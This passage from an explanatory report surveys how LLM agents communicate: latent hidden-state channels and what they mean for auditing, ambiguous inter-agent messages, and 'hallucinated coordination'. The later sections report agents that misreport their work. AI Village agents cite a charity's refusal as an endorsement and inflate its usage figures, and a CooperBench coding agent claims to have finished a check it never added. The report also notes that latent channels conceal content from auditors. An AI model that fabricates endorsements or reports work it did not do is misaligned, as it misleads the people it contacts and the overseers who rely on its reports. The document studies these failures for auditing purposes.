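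The receiver has to learn to use this input, so training rewards it for solving the task and for making different predictions when it gets a message from the wrong task. Because the receiver could earn the second reward with arbitrary changes, a further term keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. Du and colleagues also trained a sender to compress its message to as few as eight hidden states, which made communication up to 24 times faster.

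Du and colleagues tested Interlat mainly on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B and familiar kinds of tasks, the receiver succeeded in 70.5 percent of cases with hidden states and 64.3 percent when the written plan replaced them. A separate model fine-tuned on complete written plans reached 67.1 percent. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, that text-trained model scored higher overall, with 38.4 percent against Interlat's 36.9, and Interlat scored higher only on the hardest level. The researchers present the work as a feasibility study.

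StateBridge, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, needs no training. The sender again writes a message, and the software keeps the last 64 hidden states. It then converts them in three steps:

1. It treats the hidden states and the embeddings of the same 64 tokens as two clouds of points, evens out their spread and finds the rotation that best lays one over the other.
2. It shrinks the vectors to the usual size of an embedding. In Qwen3-4B, hidden states are about 140 times as large as embeddings, and without this step they would dominate the receiver's attention.
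3. It moves each vector 30 percent of the way towards the nearest token embedding.

The software puts the result in front of the receiver's prompt. Peng and colleagues report that their method had the best or equal-best score in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task, with averages 2.8 to 4.1 points above text. They also tested LatentMAS on a model from another family, OLMo3-7B-Think, where it averaged 55.1 percent against 73.9 for text, which is a serious reason to doubt how far the Qwen3 results carry over. Their own gains on the two smaller Qwen3 models are less certain. The text and LatentMAS scores they give for those models match those of Zou and colleagues to the decimal, so Peng and colleagues seem to have copied them, and differences in set-up may explain part of the gains.

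ThoughtComm, the system in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025), pools the states of all the agents. In each round, a network called an autoencoder compresses the combined states into a smaller set of numbers, the latent thoughts, and learns to rebuild the original states from them. A penalty during training keeps the number of links between thoughts and states low. The remaining links indicate which thoughts belong to which agents, and the system uses these links to decide what to insert before each agent's input. The links would give an auditor a partial record of who shared what, but the latent thoughts have no labels to explain them.

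*XBridge* (2026) keeps part of the message in words. It reports that a channel between different model families has to preserve exact entities, so it sends these as discrete tokens alongside the latent part. In tests on three model families and seven benchmarks, it reports better performance than text, with latency eleven times lower. If the shop's agents used such a channel, a product name might stay readable even though the request around it did not.

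### What "40,000 bits" measures

The usual argument for these channels is that a token can carry about 15 bits and a hidden state about 40,000. Du and colleagues repeat these figures from an earlier paper. Liu bases the first on the size of the vocabulary and the second on the space needed to store a hidden state. Choosing one token out of 32,768 can convey at most $\log_2 32{,}768 = 15$ bits. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up $2{,}560 \times 16 = 40{,}960$ bits, close to the usual figure. Liu assumes at least 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, but says only that the capacity exceeds 40,000.

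The token can carry at most 15 bits of information, whereas 40,960 bits is the space used to store the hidden state. Storing the same hidden state at 32 bits per number would double that figure without the model computing anything more. The token can also carry much less than its maximum. In the delivery example, the choice among the three days conveys only about 1.4 bits, because two of them were far more likely than the third.

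A hidden state also can't contain more information than the input it comes from. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same state, apart from rounding. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token conveys at most 17.2 bits, so a state that the model computed from 200 tokens of text holds at most

$$200 \times 17.2 = 3{,}440 \text{ bits}$$

A receiver that runs on the same model and already has those 200 tokens could compute the state itself, so the message would save it some computation but add no information. The channel is more useful when the sender has read something the receiver hasn't, but then a few sentences of text might convey the relevant part just as well.

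Peng and colleagues acknowledge that how much the receiver can use is a separate question. When they doubled the StateBridge message from 64 to 128 hidden states, scores fell on all five tasks. Du and colleagues still got competitive results with eight states. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent thoughts in Qwen3-8B could in theory be 377 times as efficient as text, but on medical exam questions with that model, LatentMAS was 2.1 times as fast as text agents and 0.3 points more accurate. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* tests whether the receiver uses the content of the messages at all, which these scores do not establish.

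### What an auditor would have to save

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent learns from a planning agent that the supplier has reserved twenty units. If the planning agent wrote this down, an auditor can compare the sentence with the supplier's stock system. If it passed on a KV cache, the auditor has no sentence to compare. How much readable text remains depends on the design:

| Design | What the sender passes on | Where it enters the receiver | Text an auditor could save |
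|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averages of token embeddings | Input | Nearest word for each average |
| LatentMAS | KV cache from all layers | In front of the receiver's cache | None from the agents before the solver, unless they run in debug mode |
| Cache-to-Cache | KV cache for the question | Added to the receiver's cache | The question, but no message |
| Interlat | Hidden states of a message | Input, through an adapter | The written plan, unless the sender compresses |
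| StateBridge | Last 64 hidden states of a message | In front of the prompt | The written message |

The debug mode of LatentMAS converts latent thoughts into text so that people can trace errors. With StateBridge, and with Interlat before compression, the sender already writes text, so a company could keep it.

That text might not match what the receiver got. Peng and colleagues had a planner write a 185-token plan for diagnosing a patient, then gave a critic only the last 16 hidden states and asked it to restate the plan. The critic named clinical features and ruled out other illnesses, although the plan's last 16 tokens contained only a fragment of a sentence. It also used the term "koilonychia" where the plan said "flat nails". They take this as evidence that the hidden states carry more information than the words. But the critic's model could have supplied the term from its general medical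 knowledge, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A saved cache is useful only with the model that produced it, or with a network trained to convert it. Fu and colleagues found that the caches of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, two models from the same family, lay far apart until a trained network converted them. A company would therefore have to archive the exact version of the model, along with any fuser or adapter. If it deleted the old weights after an update, it could still prove that one agent had sent another a particular cache, but nobody could test how that cache affected the receiving agent. Fu and colleagues mention privacy as a possible benefit of sending caches without text, since this exposes less of the content, but it would also hide the content from an auditor.

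The logs would also be very large. The published configuration of Qwen3-8B gives 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. For every token, the cache holds one set of keys and one set of values, normally at two bytes per number:

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the cache is roughly 37,000 times as large.

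In a chain of agents, the cache also grows with every handoff. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the memory that agent *i* passes on as

$$M_i = M_{i-1} \oplus M_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus M_{i,\text{reasoning}}$$

Each agent passes on the memory it inherited, followed by the cache for its own input and the cache for its latent thoughts. If a planner, a critic and a refiner each add 1,000 positions, they pass on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 positions respectively. Saving all three handoffs in full would take about 885 megabytes for one task. Saving only what each agent added would take 442 megabytes, while 3,000 tokens of text would fit in 12 kilobytes. StateBridge messages are much smaller than these caches, at about half a megabyte for 64 hidden states of Qwen3-8B.

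A company could save space by storing the inputs and recomputing the cache when an auditor asks for it. The latent steps in LatentMAS don't choose tokens at random, so the same inputs and weights should produce nearly the same cache. Small rounding differences between computers could still build up over many steps. The company would also need to keep every tool result the agents read.

### Prototypes and products

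The papers on these designs report benchmark experiments, often with published code, rather than use in commercial products. Some of the CIPHER work took place at ByteDance, and some of the Interlat work at Alibaba. Liu notes that the methods need access to both models' internals, so a developer who rents a closed model over the internet can't build such a channel. The company that runs the model could, and the agents' final answers might not reveal the channel.

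An auditor may also see KV caches being reused in ordinary systems. When several requests begin with the same text, the software can reuse the cache for that text instead of computing it again. Liu distinguishes this reuse from latent messages because its purpose is to avoid repeated work. The text behind a reused cache still exists, and an auditor can read it.

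## Ambiguous messages and mismatched context

A message between agents can sound fluent and specific and still have two readings, and the sender may intend one while the receiver acts on the other. A language model does not normally list the possible readings before it answers, and its context may favour one so strongly that the other never appears in the output. If the reply fits both readings, neither agent gets any sign that they have misunderstood each other.

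### Where a second reading comes from

Ambiguity often comes from a word or phrase that could refer to several things. For example, a planning agent may write "update the config file" when the project has one config file for testing and another for the live service. An agent told to book a hotel in Springfield must choose among many American towns with that name. Phrases such as "the previous one" depend on the order of the messages, so if a third agent's message arrives in between, the receiver may choose a different item from the one the sender meant.

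Numbers cause similar trouble when agents don't share a frame of reference, such as where counting starts or which axis comes first. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, show this happening between two copies of the model Grok-3. Each agent had a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on a route. The first agent gave positions as row and then column, without saying so, and the second used column and then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which look the same in either order, so those two positions gave no hint of the mix-up. (The first agent also described a square it could not see as open, so this was not the only mistake.)

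Agents with different jobs may also mean different things by the same word, as with "stable" in Reid and colleagues' power-cut scenario. Suppose a sales agent asks a finance agent for the number of active customers and is told "4,120". The sales agent may mean everyone who logged in this month, while the finance agent may count everyone with a paid contract. The number looks precise, but the sales agent can't tell from it which customers were counted.

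The instruction "Delete the old logs and backups by midnight" is ambiguous because "old" may or may not apply to the backups. The deadline is also unclear if the agents run in different time zones.

Even when every word of a message is clear, its intent can be uncertain. "The invoice can go out now" could be a report that the invoice is ready, a suggestion to send it, or permission to do so. All three are sent as the same plain text, and A2A and MCP have no label to distinguish them. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable weakness in groups of robots. Each robot's language model takes in its instructions, its own observations and the other robots' messages as one context, where it can treat an unchecked claim as an established fact or an approval.

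### Twelve readings of one request

The buyer agent's request to "hold twenty units until Friday" combines several of these problems:

| Phrase | Possible readings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "hold" | reserve the stock; keep the price; delay a shipment | 3 |
| "units" | single items; cartons | 2 |
| "until Friday" | to the end of Thursday; to the end of Friday | 2 |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, not counting time zones. Context can rule some out. For example, if the buyer has no shipment on the way, eight remain.

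The reply "Noted" rules out none of the twelve combinations, since the supplier agent could have written it under any of them. "Reserved" would have left four combinations, and "Twenty cartons reserved" would have left two. "Twenty cartons reserved until the end of Friday" would have committed the supplier agent to one reading, and a buyer agent that wanted twenty single items could have objected.

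Two agents can easily end up with different combinations even if both usually choose the most natural reading of each phrase. Suppose each agent, independently of the other, takes "hold" to mean reserving stock 80 percent of the time and picks each of the other two readings 10 percent of the time. Suppose it also takes "units" to mean single items 90 percent of the time, and includes Friday 60 percent of the time. The chance that they agree on all three phrases is then

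$$(0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2)\,(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)\,(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) \approx 0.28$$

These percentages are invented, and two agents that run on the same model would probably agree more often, because they tend to interpret messages the same way. Many mismatches do no harm. If the supplier has plenty of stock all week, it doesn't matter whether the reservation ends on Thursday or Friday.

### How people build common ground

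People's messages are just as ambiguous, but people check whether they have been understood. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account of this in 1991. People in a conversation have common ground, which is the knowledge they know they share. They keep looking for evidence that the other person has understood them, and giving evidence of their own understanding. A remark becomes part of the common ground once the listener has accepted it. Psychologists call this process grounding, which is different from grounding a claim in evidence.

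*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) illustrates the steps with a puzzle that two partners solve together. One asks for clarification ("which red piece?"), the other repairs the description by mentioning the stripes on the piece, and the first accepts it ("Done. What is next?"). In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) report a study of several languages which found that people in conversation start a repair every 84 seconds on average.

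How much evidence they need depends on the purpose. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Brennan co-wrote, contrasts air traffic control, which may require perfect accuracy, with small talk in a checkout line. People put in about as much joint effort as the purpose requires. The effort also falls over time, because partners settle on short names for things they have already discussed. In one of the paper's experiments, two people who had to describe baskets to each other came to call one basket the "scary rodent".

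By this standard, "Noted" gives almost no evidence of understanding. That is enough for a remark about opening hours, but a buyer about to stop looking for other suppliers needs stronger evidence.

### Whether agents ask

Ali and colleagues tested whether models ask when they are unsure. In their game, a model saw three pictures, each a grid of nine coloured squares, and a person's description of one of them, such as "Middle square is dark purple". The model had to pick the right picture. The researchers first ran each model five times per item and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as a measure of its confidence. They then ran the models again with an instruction to ask a question when uncertain. The results for about 480 items were:

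| Model | Correct at first | Confidence | Asked a question | Correct when it answered instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | almost never | 46% |

The smallest model chose the wrong picture more than half the time and did not express uncertainty. GPT-5-mini was much more accurate and asked questions more often on harder items. The larger Qwen model asked about as often on easy items as on hard ones. Only 42 percent of its 116 questions were relevant to the task, and many were vague, such as asking which grid the speaker meant. Even when a model asks questions, the answers may not help it. When one of the researchers answered the Qwen model's questions, its accuracy on those items fell slightly, from 78 to 74 percent.

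Tests with other tasks give similar results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews a benchmark in which ten models asked too few questions, and asked even fewer as the conversation went on. In another benchmark it covers, agents tended to make up details they lacked for a tool call. An agent would make a similar mistake if the supplier's "reserve_stock" tool required an end date and the agent filled one in without checking which day the buyer meant. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the habit to training, which focuses much more on answering questions than on judging when to ask them.

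Models sometimes ask for clarification where people would not. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared models and people on conversations about placing blocks. People rarely asked directly about ambiguous wording, while a model given the phrase "the previous one" offered the two possible meanings and asked which was right. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't ask is always guessing, and would do better to test the particular model and prompt.

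In these experiments the models dealt with human wording. When both sides are agents, they can check with each other often and still go wrong. Zeng and colleagues ran four rounds of a task in which one partner described the same twelve baskets in order and the other picked them out of sixteen. The 32 human pairs improved from about 80 percent correct to over 90, while the 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell from 92 percent to 77. The agents confirmed constantly, often by repeating the whole description, and some asked for confirmation at the end of every turn. Sometimes the describing agent's answer seemed to clear up the problem, but the other agent still picked the wrong basket.

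The decline may be partly because the main experiment ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was between 92 and 100 percent, though with only one or two runs per setting. Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got at most 63 percent right in any round, again with only one or two runs per setting. This result matters for the buyer and supplier, whose companies may well have chosen different models.

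Davidson and colleagues ran maze experiments with 32 models. Nearly every model did worse when solving a maze with a copy of itself than when working alone with both halves of the map. The reason was often visible in the first message. The model o3 began by setting out a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the missing squares, whereas GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant. Across a large sample of runs, pairs that did more of this groundwork also got better results, even after the researchers controlled for model family and route length. However, the instructions may have discouraged questions by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry.

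### Clear words, different versions

Agents can misunderstand each other even when a message is clearly worded, because they hold different versions of the facts. Suppose the buyer agent writes "reserve the quantity in the order file". If the buyer's copy of the file lists twenty but the supplier is still using yesterday's copy, which lists fifteen, the supplier agent will reserve fifteen and both agents will consider the request fulfilled. Rewording the message would help only if it included the number or identified the file version.

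In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe mismatched context in a home-automation system that they used every day. Three agents, running on a Mac mini, an Android phone and a small Intel computer, controlled lights, switches and sensors. They coordinated through a message service and at first had no shared files. When they worked on a task together, they copied the full task specification into their messages instead of referring to a master copy. Each agent could then change its own copy without the others noticing, and the copies diverged within minutes. One agent also took part in an experiment through the message service, but its other session, which talked to people over the chat app Telegram, had no record of the experiment and would have given a sincere but useless answer if asked about it.

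The researchers responded by putting the shared information in Git, a version-control system. An agent can compare the version it last read with the current one to see whether its copy is out of date, and Git reports conflicting changes. The researchers don't say how often copies diverged before or after this change. They observed drift in a single small system, so their observation doesn't establish how common it is.

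Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) run a more controlled test in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents share a stock of materials such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need certain combinations. Each agent can send up to five messages before they order separately. If their combined orders exceed the stock, neither earns anything in that round. The study covers 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The agents volunteered details of their projects in only 56 percent of rounds.

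In half of the conditions, one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds while the other kept it. The share of rounds with the best possible joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better after the resets, perhaps because its pairs talked longer before they ordered.

In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the researchers also gave both agents the full details of each other's projects before the conversation. A language model judge had labelled 37.5 percent of this pair's earlier rounds as showing "misaligned mental models". With the added details, that figure dropped to 1 percent. The pair also over-ordered less often, in 8.1 percent of rounds instead of 12.3, but did not find the best joint result more often (50.0 percent against 52.9). Sharing these details thus seems to remove most disagreement about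 the situation, at least in the judge's view, but the agents may still fail to work out a good plan together.

### Why a judge can miss the ambiguity

A person or model that reviews a trace is likely to settle on one reading of an ambiguous message, just as the agents did. An auditor who reads it as the buyer did will think the supplier broke a promise, while one who reads it as the supplier did will think the buyer assumed too much. Either way, the auditor blames one agent and doesn't report the ambiguity. Knowing how the exchange ended makes this worse, because one reading usually looks obvious in hindsight.

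Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they can't ask questions. In a classic experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, people who took part in a conversation identified the objects under discussion more accurately than people who only listened. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) had models listen to recorded human conversations. According to Zeng and colleagues, the models did much worse than human listeners and did not improve as the speakers returned to the same objects.

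Zeng and colleagues also cite work in which models recognised some misunderstandings in transcripts, especially where someone had asked a clarifying question, which does not happen in a silent misreading. The models often missed subtler signs. Yao and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 40 rounds using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most labels scored about 0.40 or more. The lowest score, 0.30, was for whether the agents had recovered from a misunderstanding, which an auditor would particularly want to know.

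Davidson and colleagues partly avoided the problem when grading the mazes. They used a model to extract the agreed route from the conversation, then checked that route under many coordinate systems so that an unusual but consistent choice would not count as a mistake. This works because a maze has a limited number of plausible coordinate systems and a computer can check the route. The check doesn't show whether both agents had the same system in mind.

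### Giving the message to several readers

An auditor can look for other readings directly by giving the message to several independent readers, each with the context that one of the agents actually had. For the buyer's request, the test would go like this:

1. Recover what the buyer agent had in its context when it wrote the message, and what the supplier agent had when it processed it. Leave out everything that happened later.
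2. Give the request and the buyer's context to several fresh copies of a model, and the request and the supplier's context to several others. No reader sees another reader's answer.
3. Ask each reader for specifics, such as what the supplier should do, with how many items, until when, and whether the message requests or authorises it. Asking only whether the message is clear would invite a simple yes.
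4. Compare the answers, first among readers with the same context and then between the two groups.

| Buyer-context readers | Supplier-context readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on reserving stock | Agree on reserving stock | The request was probably clear to both agents |
| Agree on reserving stock | Agree on keeping the price | Each context favours a different reading, and neither agent had a reason to ask |
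| Disagree among themselves | Disagree among themselves | The wording is ambiguous even with the context |

Suppose an auditor gives the message to five readers with the buyer's context and five with the supplier's. All five buyer-context readers say the supplier should reserve stock. One supplier-context reader agrees with them, and the other four say the supplier should keep the price. If the auditor pairs each buyer-context reader with each supplier-context reader, only 5 of the 25 pairs (20 percent) agree. Among the supplier-context readers alone, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so an auditor who gave the message only to them would see a fairly clear message about prices.

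To find out whether old information caused the difference, the auditor can replace an outdated file in the supplier's context with the current one and repeat the test. If the two groups now agree, the file was the problem; otherwise, the wording or some other part of the context is responsible. The auditor should also compare the readers' answers with what the supplier agent did, because the answers only show how a model is likely to interpret the message.

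The best readers to stand in for the agent are copies of its own model, but they can share its blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may all fail on the same input, so their agreement can look more reliable than it is. For example, in an experiment by Ali and colleagues, five runs of the smallest Qwen model gave the same answer 88 percent of the time on average, but the most common answer was right for only 53 percent of items. Readers based on other models would help to reveal readings that the agent's own model tends to overlook.

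No published study appears to have validated this test. The closest is *LexiCoord* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026), a game in which two people and four language models choose among listed meanings of an ambiguous word. All six agreed at the first attempt in about 70 percent of games and eventually in 99 percent. The initial disagreements suggest that several readers can reveal ambiguities that one reader would miss. But all the players had the same sentence and the same list of meanings, and the leader announced a preferred meaning at the start, so the results are weak evidence about agents whose contexts differ. In *Beyond Single Models* (2025), three models independently judge whether an instruction is clear and suggest a question if it is not. This only works if the models notice the ambiguity, and an agent that has silently chosen one reading may not.

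To validate the test, researchers would need exchanges in which they know what the sender meant and what the receiver did. They could then measure how often disagreement among readers predicts a real misunderstanding and how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms could be common, because almost any sentence has a second reading if a reader looks for one. When the agents belong to two companies, the test also depends on the other company's cooperation.

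## Hallucinated coordination: agreement and shared knowledge that never existed

Agents can act on agreements that nobody made. For example, one agent writes "as we agreed, I'll leave the login page to you", although its partner has never mentioned the login page, and the finished program has no way to log in. This differs from ambiguity, where each agent's reading has at least some basis in the message. Researchers have no settled definition of "hallucinated coordination", but a workable one is that agents act as if they had shared information, reached an agreement or finished joint work when the record does not support it. The record here is the trace, plus whatever the work should have changed, such as a file or a stock system.

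### Related terms

The nearest established term is "communication hallucinations". Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey, use it for exchanges that look meaningful but carry inaccurate, misleading or fabricated information and so undermine the joint work. They name three causes:

- Erroneous message propagation: an agent's model invents a fact or misreads its input, and the agent passes the result on as if it were reliable. Repetitive messages can bury the important point, and agents with unequal access to information may send vague instructions.
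- Uncoordinated communication protocols: agents process messages at different times or write them in inconsistent formats, and no confirmation step catches a message that arrives late or not at all.
- Ineffective network updates: in systems that change who writes to whom, the connections can go out of date, so messages reach the wrong agents.

The two terms overlap only partly. A supplier agent that reports thirty units in stock when the warehouse holds ten has sent false information, which fits the survey's definition. But the buyer agent received that figure, so the two agents do share the information, even though it is false. In the exchange that ended with "Noted", neither agent sent a false message. The buyer agent wrote "twenty units reserved" into its own plan, where the supplier agent could not see it and object.

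Lin and colleagues use a separate category, execution hallucinations, for an agent's claims to have completed steps it never carried out. Such a claim becomes a coordination problem once another agent relies on it.

Agents can coordinate poorly without hallucinating the coordination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) distinguishes wrong actions from hallucinated ones, which result from information the agent fabricated or misperceived. By the same logic, two agents that openly agree on a bad delivery date have still coordinated. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) deals with unsupported claims that spread through a group until agents take one another's agreement as evidence. Those agents do agree, but on something false.

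### Four forms and the evidence for each

Hallucinated coordination takes at least four forms, and an auditor needs different evidence to expose each one. The examples below extend the invented exchange between the shop and its supplier.

| Form | What the buyer agent might write | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts about what the partner sees | "Your stock screen shows thirty units" | The supplier agent's inputs, and every message it had sent by then |
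| Agreement inferred from a non-committal reply | "You agreed to reserve twenty units" | The exact reply, and the absence of a reservation |
| Reports of work or messages that did not occur | "I sent you the order form this morning" | No matching tool call, delivery record or changed file |
| Writing the partner's side of the exchange | "Supplier: confirmed, twenty units" | The buyer's model generated the line, and the supplier's log has no such message |

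The order of events matters in all four. If an hour later the supplier agent mentions thirty units, a reader of the whole trace may assume the buyer agent already knew. The auditor therefore has to compare each claim with what the agent had received before making it.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case close to the first form. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route across a street map of seven by seven squares. Agent 1 could see one-way streets and open squares, while Agent 2 could also see walls. Early on, Agent 2 sent what it called a combined map, before Agent 1 had shared anything that could be placed on a map.

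Six of the eight walls in the message were in the wrong place, even by Agent 2's own view. Agent 2 had swapped rows and columns, so the wall at (3,1) became (1,3). The other two walls, at (1,1) and (3,3), were correct only because their coordinates are the same in either order. Agent 1 corrected some coordinates in its next message but did not question the walls, and the misplaced ones carried over into the route the agents agreed on.

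The paper calls these walls "fabricated", though Agent 2 arguably misplaced real ones. Agent 2 did invent the claim that it had combined two views. The rest of the exchange looked orderly. One agent had asked what the other half looked like, and Agent 1 checked the route step by step. An auditor would have needed Agent 2's original map to find the mistake.

Reid and colleagues point out that agents may overlook what others do or do not know, even when each behaves rationally on its own information. An agent that wrongly assumes its partner knows a fact will leave it out of its messages, so the trace contains no false statement for an auditor to find.

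One case of inferred agreement comes from the AI Village, where agents pursue open-ended goals using email, a group chat and shared documents. In October 2025 their goal was to reduce global poverty. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and emailed more than fifty organisations about it. The charity Heifer International politely declined, but the agents then cited it as "social proof" in their follow-up emails.

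Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents stored this supposed endorsement in memory as something to include in all future outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90 percent.

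Heifer is an organisation of people, and its reply was a refusal, which makes the case more extreme than a misread "Noted". The details are uncertain. According to AI Digest's summary, Heifer reviewed the tool, but a language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. Kozobarich thinks the reply was probably automated. On either account, an auditor who traced the endorsement to its source would have found one email, which was a refusal.

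Agents can treat even a partner's silence as agreement. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents add features to the same program. In one run, an agent asked its partner "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. Both continued with assumptions that may have been incompatible.

In another pair from the same study, one agent reported work it had not done. It promised to add a bypass check at lines 100 to 104 and later said it had finished, but the check was missing when the software merged the two agents' code. The partner had built on this claim and could not verify it, because each agent worked on a separate copy of the program. Khatua and colleagues call the result "false shared context". An auditor can detect the false report in seconds by comparing it with the changes to the file.

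Nonexistent objects can be harder to disprove. Kozobarich describes agents in the AI Village that hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting, because their logs were full of the search. The logs were evidence only of the search, so an auditor would have to look for the event that created the document. If that event is missing, later references to the document do not make up for it, however many there are.

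In the fourth form, an agent writes its partner's reply itself. This can happen because a language model continues text, and in a conversation with labelled turns, the partner's reply is a likely continuation of the model's own message. Training normally prevents this, as does software that cuts off the output at the end of a turn. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the software put a label in front of each message from the other agent. When messages are labelled this way, an auditor can look for invented replies by searching an agent's own output for the label.

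No published study appears to document a clear case of this between two separate agents. The closest example is another run by Sun and colleagues, in which two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro each saw part of a floor plan. Agent 1 asked where the goal was and what the right half looked like. Agent 2 replied with a single message containing a combined map, a route, a check of the route and the marker that ends the conversation. It proposed the route and approved it for both agents. Agent 2's map showed a wall at (3,4), but its check listed the same square as open, and Agent 1 had no chance to point this out.

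### The collaboration tax

Sun and colleagues took these cases from a larger experiment that measures how much two agents lose by having to coordinate. They define the collaboration tax of a model *M* on a task *T* as

$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T)$$

Here $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of one copy of the model with all the information, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies that each have part of it. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. If one agent with the whole map scores 0.90 and two agents that each have half of it score 0.60, the tax is 0.30, or a third of the solo score.

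They ran 32 kinds of task with 11 models from 7 providers, 50 times per condition, for a total of 17,600 conversations between copies of the same model. Neither agent could solve the task from its own view alone. The two exchanged messages until one ended the conversation with an answer or they reached 50 exchanges. A fixed model then extracted the answer from the transcript, and a program scored it. For the path tasks, the program accepted sixteen coordinate schemes, as in the maze experiments of Davidson and colleagues.

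The tasks fall into three families. The eleven spatial tasks include mazes and street maps, where agents have to settle on coordinates. The eleven relational tasks, such as questions about family trees, require them to use the same words and categories. The ten constraint tasks include seating plans and meeting schedules, where numbering and order can cause confusion. Average scores over all the models were:

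| Family | One agent, full information | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Tax | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 | 15% |

The relative loss over all tasks was 28 percent. Sun and colleagues calculated it separately for each model and task before averaging, so it differs slightly from the tax divided by the solo score.

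The column for one agent with both partial views shows a loss of only 0.03 to 0.05 points, although that agent had to merge the same incomplete descriptions as a pair would. Between 80 and 86 percent of the pairs' loss therefore arose only when the views were split between two agents. Long conversations that reached the limit do not explain that loss either, because leaving them out lowers the overall loss by less than one percentage point.

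Every model lost most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. Sun and colleagues report that the loss shrinks steadily as models become more capable, with the weakest losing about half its solo score. But they give no separate ranking of capability and seem to order the models by average loss, which would partly guarantee a steady decline. The difference between the extremes is still large. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 scores 0.994 alone and 0.932 in pairs, a loss of about six points.

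For some strong models, the comparison may exaggerate the tax. The solo agent could review its answer before grading, on the reasoning that a partner's messages give a pair similar opportunities. This review barely changed GPT-5's score, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.899 to 0.945. Pairs of that model averaged 0.869, so its tax is 0.076 with the solo review and 0.030 without it. Removing the review narrows the gap because it lowers the solo score, although Sun and colleagues write that it would if anything widen the gap.

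They also paired gpt-4.1-nano, a weak model, with each of three stronger ones. Two copies of the weak model averaged 0.352, and the mixed pairs averaged between 0.71 and 0.76. The mixed pairs did worse than two copies of the stronger model, but better than the midpoint between the two same-model scores. With only three pairings, all involving the same weak model, these results provide little evidence about the shop and its supplier, whose models may be equally strong and differ in other ways.

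### Four stages at which a conversation can fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a model write 700 short descriptions of failed conversations, without giving it a list of possible faults. Software sorted the descriptions into 16 groups by wording. The researchers then assigned each group to one of four stages drawn from the theory of common ground. A judge model decided, for each conversation, whether the agents had completed each stage.

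To validate the judge, four experts labelled 100 of the conversations without seeing its answers. Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, can measure their agreement, and 1 again means perfect agreement.

| Stage | The pair completes it if | Agreement among experts | Judge against expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | every claim goes back to something that one of the agents stated | 0.40 | 0.71 |
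| Querying | an agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Integration | an agent writes out the facts from both views before the decisive claim | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Re-derivation | the receiving agent works through the answer again before either agent ends the conversation | 0.57 | 0.51 |

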